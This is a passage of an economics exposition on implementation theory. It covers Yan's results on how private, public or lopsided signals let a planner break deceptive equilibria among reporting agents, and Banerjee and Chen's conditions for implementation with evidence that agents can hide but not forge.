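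Yan proves a more general result. Consider a deception α and an agent whose best report in the direct mechanism is the truth, whatever the others report. Suppose α turns one profile of the others' types, θ¹, into θ², and another, θ³, into θ⁴, but does not turn θ² into θ³ or θ⁴ into θ¹. Suppose also that every type of this agent likes the outcome for θ¹ at least as much as the one for θ², and the outcome for θ³ at least as much as the one for θ⁴, and that at least one type has a strict preference in both cases. Then there is a two-valued signal that lets her undermine α if it is accurate enough. One value must be likely at θ¹ and θ⁴, and the other at θ² and θ³. In the example the four profiles are HH, LL, HL and LH, so a signal about the junior analyst alone is enough.

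The construction uses a different proposal after each value of the signal, so it matters whether the board knows which value the chief executive has seen. Yan acknowledges that a signal becomes part of its recipient's private information, and that a mechanism should have each agent state what she would do for every combination of type and signal. He describes his analysis as an equivalent formulation, in which he first resolves the uncertainty about signals and then checks whether the planner can implement the function in each resulting "interim game".

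Both formulations have the same incentive compatibility condition, which is that an honest agent must have no reason to lie after any signal. They differ in how they treat objections. If the board sees the signal, it can run the honesty test using the chief executive's actual beliefs. If she alone sees it, her proposal has to pass the test after every signal she might have received, but it has to leave her better off under the lie after only one of them. Whether the stricter first requirement or the looser second one matters more depends on the signal.

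Yan says he is agnostic about where signals come from, and his formulation fits some sources well. For example, if the board commissions a market survey and shares it with the chief executive, both know the result. The board would then have to apply the right test without announcing the signal, or the analysts would learn it too.

### Only the chief executive sees it

Now suppose that the signal is the same but the board doesn't see it. The two proposals have the following average effect on the chief executive:

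| Proposal | Honest analysts, "high" | Honest analysts, "low" | Lying analysts, "high" | Lying analysts, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange HH and LL | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Exchange HL and LH | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 |

A chief executive who has seen "low" thinks that LL is three times as likely as HH. If the analysts are honest, she would want to swap the outcomes for LL and HH, because the firm would then probably invest. The board can't accept this proposal from her without destroying the equilibrium it wants to keep. Asking her which signal she has seen doesn't help, since she would say "high" to get the proposal accepted. Swapping the outcomes for HL and LH has the same problem when she has seen "high".

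No other proposal or mechanism would do better. Swapping H with L and "high" with "low" throughout leaves every probability unchanged. For example, HH with "high" has probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, as does LL with "low", while HL with "high" and LH with "low" each have probability 1/24.

Any mechanism with an equilibrium that gives the board what it wants also has a second equilibrium, in which each analyst behaves as the first prescribes for the opposite sign and the chief executive behaves as it prescribes for the opposite signal. Each of them expects the same messages, with the same probabilities, as someone with the opposite observation would expect in the first equilibrium. Nobody's payoff depends on what anyone has seen, so the same behaviour is best for both. In the second equilibrium, the firm leaves the market when both analysts have seen high demand and invests when both have seen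 low.

The argument covers mechanisms with lotteries, large side payments or many stages. It also holds however accurate the signal is. Even a chief executive who knew for certain what the junior analyst had seen would be no use to the board if she were the only one who knew. Showing the signal to all four employees but not the board wouldn't help either, because the employees could all swap its name together. The board needs some way to tell which word goes with which state of demand, and a private signal with this symmetry doesn't provide one.

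### A private signal with unequal errors

The symmetry depends on the signal being equally accurate in both directions, which few real tests are. Suppose it reads "high" with probability 0.9 if the junior analyst has seen H, and with probability 0.2 if he has seen L. Only the chief executive sees it. Her beliefs are then:

| True profile | After "high" | After "low" |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 18/33 | 2/27 |
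| HL | 2/33 | 8/27 |
| LH | 9/33 | 1/27 |
| LL | 4/33 | 16/27 |

Suppose she proposes that the firm keep the status quo if the analysts report LH and leave the market if they report HL, paying each analyst 1 in either case. Everything else stays as before. If they report LH, she would get 6 − 2 = 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If they report HL, she would get 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 6, a loss of 5.

| Signal | Average effect if analysts are honest | Average effect if they always lie |
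|---|---|---|
| "High" | 9/33 − 5 × 2/33 = −1/33 | 2/33 − 5 × 9/33 = −43/33 |
| "Low" | 1/27 − 5 × 8/27 = −13/9 | 8/27 − 5 × 1/27 = 1/9 |

If the analysts are honest, she loses by making the proposal after either signal, so the board can accept it without knowing which signal she saw. If the analysts always lie, she gains by making it after "low", so always lying is no longer an equilibrium.

If reports are honest, she hopes the true profile is LH, which after "high" is 4.5 times as likely as HL. Under the lie, she hopes it is HL, which after "low" is 8 times as likely as LH. A proposal that loses her 5 in the bad case for every 1 it gains her in the good case is therefore unattractive when reports are honest and attractive under the lie. With the symmetric signal, both odds are 3 to 1, so no such proposal can be unattractive in one situation and attractive in the other.

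More generally, let the signal be "high" with probability p if the junior analyst has seen H and q if he has seen L. The two odds are p/q and (1 − q)/(1 − p). For an informative signal, they are equal only when p + q = 1, meaning that both kinds of error are equally common. Otherwise the odds differ, and if p/q is larger, a mirror-image proposal fits between them. But the odds may be so close that the board would need finely graded payments or lotteries to offer anything between them. For example, at p = 0.76 and q = 0.25, they are 3.04 and 3.125.

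The board also has to know the error rates, which it didn't need to know when it saw the signal itself. If the chance of a false "high" were 0.17 rather than 0.2, the first odds would be about 5.3 to 1. The chief executive would then gain by objecting after "high" even if both analysts were honest, and a board relying on the wrong figure would let her. So the private signal brings back some of the fragility of the side bets.

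The chief executive can also undermine the pooling equilibria if the rules let her propose paying only one analyst. Against always-high, she proposes to invest and pay one analyst at HH, and to leave and pay both everywhere else. If the analysts are honest, she loses 10/33 on average after "high" and 40/27 after "low". If they always report high, she saves a payment of 1 for certain. Against always-low, she proposes to leave and pay one analyst at LL, and to leave and pay both everywhere else. If the analysts were honest, she would lose 4 after "high" and 38/27 after "low". She can therefore undermine all three bad equilibria with this one private signal, and the analysts' incentives don't change because they never see it.

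### The analysts see it as well

If everyone sees the symmetric signal, including the board and both analysts, the junior analyst learns nothing, because the signal concerns only what he has seen himself. The senior analyst is in the same position as when she received the note about her colleague, so she remains honest only if the signal's accuracy is at most 2/3. A public signal with an accuracy of 3/4 therefore rules out honest reporting.

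The scheme works when the signal's accuracy is between 1/2 and 2/3. At an accuracy of 0.6, for instance, the chief executive's two exchange proposals would lose her 0.8 and 0.2 on average if the analysts were honest, and would gain her the same amounts under always-lie. These margins are smaller than before, and the board can't widen them much by improving the signal. More accuracy is always better when only the board and the chief executive see the signal, but if the senior analyst sees it too, it has to be accurate enough to tempt the chief executive and still inaccurate enough that the senior analyst ignores it.

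### Everyone knows everything except the board

The board can't fully implement its rule if all its employees know both signs for certain. With three or more such employees, honest reporting is an equilibrium, because the board can disregard a lone dissenter. But this is Maskin's setting, where full implementation also requires Maskin monotonicity. Since no employee's ranking of outcomes changes with the signs, any messages that are in equilibrium at HH are also in equilibrium at LL. Only a rule that always chooses the same outcome can then satisfy monotonicity, and the board's rule chooses different outcomes for different signs.

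Full knowledge can also have the opposite effect. Yan gives an example with five outcomes and three agents, each of whom has two equally likely types. If agents know only their own types, one type of the first agent expects 3/2 from honesty and 7/4 from lying, so the planner can't even partially implement the function. If every agent learns every type, that agent no longer gains from lying because the planner can ignore the lie. The agents' rankings do change with their types in this example, in a way that lets the function meet both of Maskin's sufficient conditions, so full implementation becomes possible.

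Yan uses the example to explain why he restricts himself to full-support signals. A signal that rules out profiles changes what an agent's type consists of, so incentive compatibility no longer applies to the same reports before and after the signal. With full-support signals, extra information can only make incentive compatibility harder to satisfy. Yan also concludes that a planner may prefer agents to have some information but not all of it. The board's case fits that description, but only if the board shares the information or the signal is lopsided.

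### Evidence that agents can hide but not forge

A board could still learn something from employees who know everything if they had documents to show. Banerjee, Chen and Sun's *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) uses such evidence to handle preferences that don't depend on the state. In that paper, everyone knows which evidence each agent has in each state. In Banerjee and Chen's *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022), the evidence each agent finds is random.

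In the basic model, all agents know the state s and the planner does not. Each agent i privately receives a set of documents E with probability pᵢ(E | s), independently of the other agents given the state. Agents can withhold any of their documents but can't invent new ones. The planner wants an outcome f(s) that depends only on the state. The planner knows an upper limit on how much any agent cares about the outcome, but nothing else about the agents' preferences, so the mechanism also has to work if those preferences are the same in every state.

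One example is a lawsuit in which both sides know whether the damage was low, medium or high. The plaintiff always wants a larger award and the defendant a smaller one. The plaintiff may have a document that rules out low damage. She has it with probability 0.6 if the damage was medium and 0.4 if it was high.

Suppose the damage was medium and both sides say it was high. No document contradicts them. The plaintiff has the document with probability 0.6, but she can hold it back in one-third of the cases where she has it. It then appears with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as if the damage had been high. Even a court that knew these probabilities could not tell the two situations apart, although the evidence is distributed differently in each.

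Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. Let αᵢ(E′ | E) be the probability that agent i shows the documents E′ when she has E, which must contain them. There is a perfect deception from s to s′ if every agent has a rule αᵢ with

Σ pᵢ(E | s)·αᵢ(E′ | E) = pᵢ(E′ | s′) for every E′,

where the sum covers every set E she might have. They note that the idea is closest to Matsushima's consistent deceptions, with the extra requirement that agents have the documents they need.

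A false claim s′ is refutable at s if some agent might have evidence at s that could never exist at s′. The condition "No Perfect Deceptions" requires f(s) to equal f(s′) whenever s′ is not refutable at s and there is a perfect deception from s to s′. Banerjee and Chen prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a finite mechanism to fully implement f whatever the agents' preferences within the known limit. Their result covers equilibria in which agents randomise, needs only two agents, and involves no payments in equilibrium.

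The proof that the condition is necessary resembles the argument about the chief executive's private signal. Suppose preferences are the same in every state, and take an equilibrium at s′. At s, let each agent use the perfect deception to pick which documents to pretend to have, and then act as someone with those documents would at s′. Everyone then faces the same distribution of messages as at s′. Since nothing refutes s′, any deviation available at s was also available to somebody at s′, who didn't find it worthwhile. The outcome meant for s′ is therefore an equilibrium outcome at s.

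For the other direction, Banerjee and Chen build a mechanism in which an agent can bet that the evidence will not look as the others claim. In their card example, someone who knows that a black card is missing from a deck can offer to receive $0.99 if a randomly drawn card is red and to pay $1 if it is black. This bet loses half a cent on average with a full deck but earns about 1.5 cents with 25 black cards. If no perfect deception exists, some agent can't reproduce the frequencies that the lie requires, however she withholds documents. There is then always a bet that loses money on average if the claim is true and makes money on average against every such attempt.

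The mechanism also has to get people to show their documents. It arranges the agents in a circle and has each make two claims about the state, one implying how her own evidence is distributed and the other implying how her neighbour's is. A scoring rule rewards her for predicting the documents her neighbour shows, and the neighbour pays a fine if his claim about himself conflicts with her claim about him. Agents also get small rewards for showing documents if the claims conflict, somebody makes a bet, or somebody forecasts that a document will refute the claim. Because of the forecasts, no payment has to be much larger than what is at stake in the decision. A planner who punished only actual refutations might need a fine ten times the stake if a refuting document turned up only one time in ten.

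With only one document, it is easy to check whether a perfect deception exists. An agent can show the document less often than she has it but not more often, so she can imitate another state only if she is at least as likely to have the document in the true state. A plaintiff with high damage, who has it with probability 0.4, can't imitate one with medium damage, who has it with probability 0.6. But the plaintiff with medium damage can imitate the one with high damage, and a perfect deception in one direction is enough to force the two awards to be equal. Now suppose a second document exists only when the damage was high, and even then with a probability of one in a thousand. A plaintiff with medium damage can never produce it, so the deception is no longer perfect and the court can give the two awards it wants.

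The condition would apply to Yan's board if the board could impose the fines. Suppose that all the employees know both signs, and that an analyst who has seen H holds a customer's order with probability 0.4, while one who has seen L never does. An order then disproves its holder's claim to have seen L, and an analyst who has seen L can't produce orders at the 0.4 rate expected of someone who has seen H. The board could therefore implement its rule, although nobody's preferences depend on the signs.

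If one in ten analysts who have seen L also holds an order, nothing is refutable any more. An analyst who has seen H can then pass for one who has seen L by showing her order only a quarter of the times she has one, and the board's rule fails. A second document would fix this, such as a cancelled contract held by 40 per cent of analysts who have seen L and 10 per cent of those who have seen H. Neither type could then imitate the other. When the board sees a signal directly, one signal is enough because nobody can withhold it.

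Banerjee and Chen's theorem doesn't cover the original problem, in which the analysts don't know each other's signs. They extend it to agents who are unsure of the state, but only if the other agents' combined information determines, exactly or almost exactly, what each agent knows. In Yan's example, a colleague's sign correctly predicts an analyst's own sign only two times in three.

Their way of checking whether agents can reproduce the right frequencies still sheds light on the chief executive's lopsided signal. To hide always-lie, she would have to say "high" 90 per cent of the time when the junior analyst falsely reports H, and 20 per cent of the time when he falsely reports L. Let x be the probability that she says "high" after seeing "high", and z the probability that she says it after seeing "low". Then

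0.2x + 0.8z = 0.9 and 0.9x + 0.1z = 0.2.

The only solution is x = 0.1 and z = 1.1, which is impossible because z is a probability and cannot exceed 1. With the symmetric signal, the corresponding equations give x = 0 and z = 1, so she only has to swap the two words.
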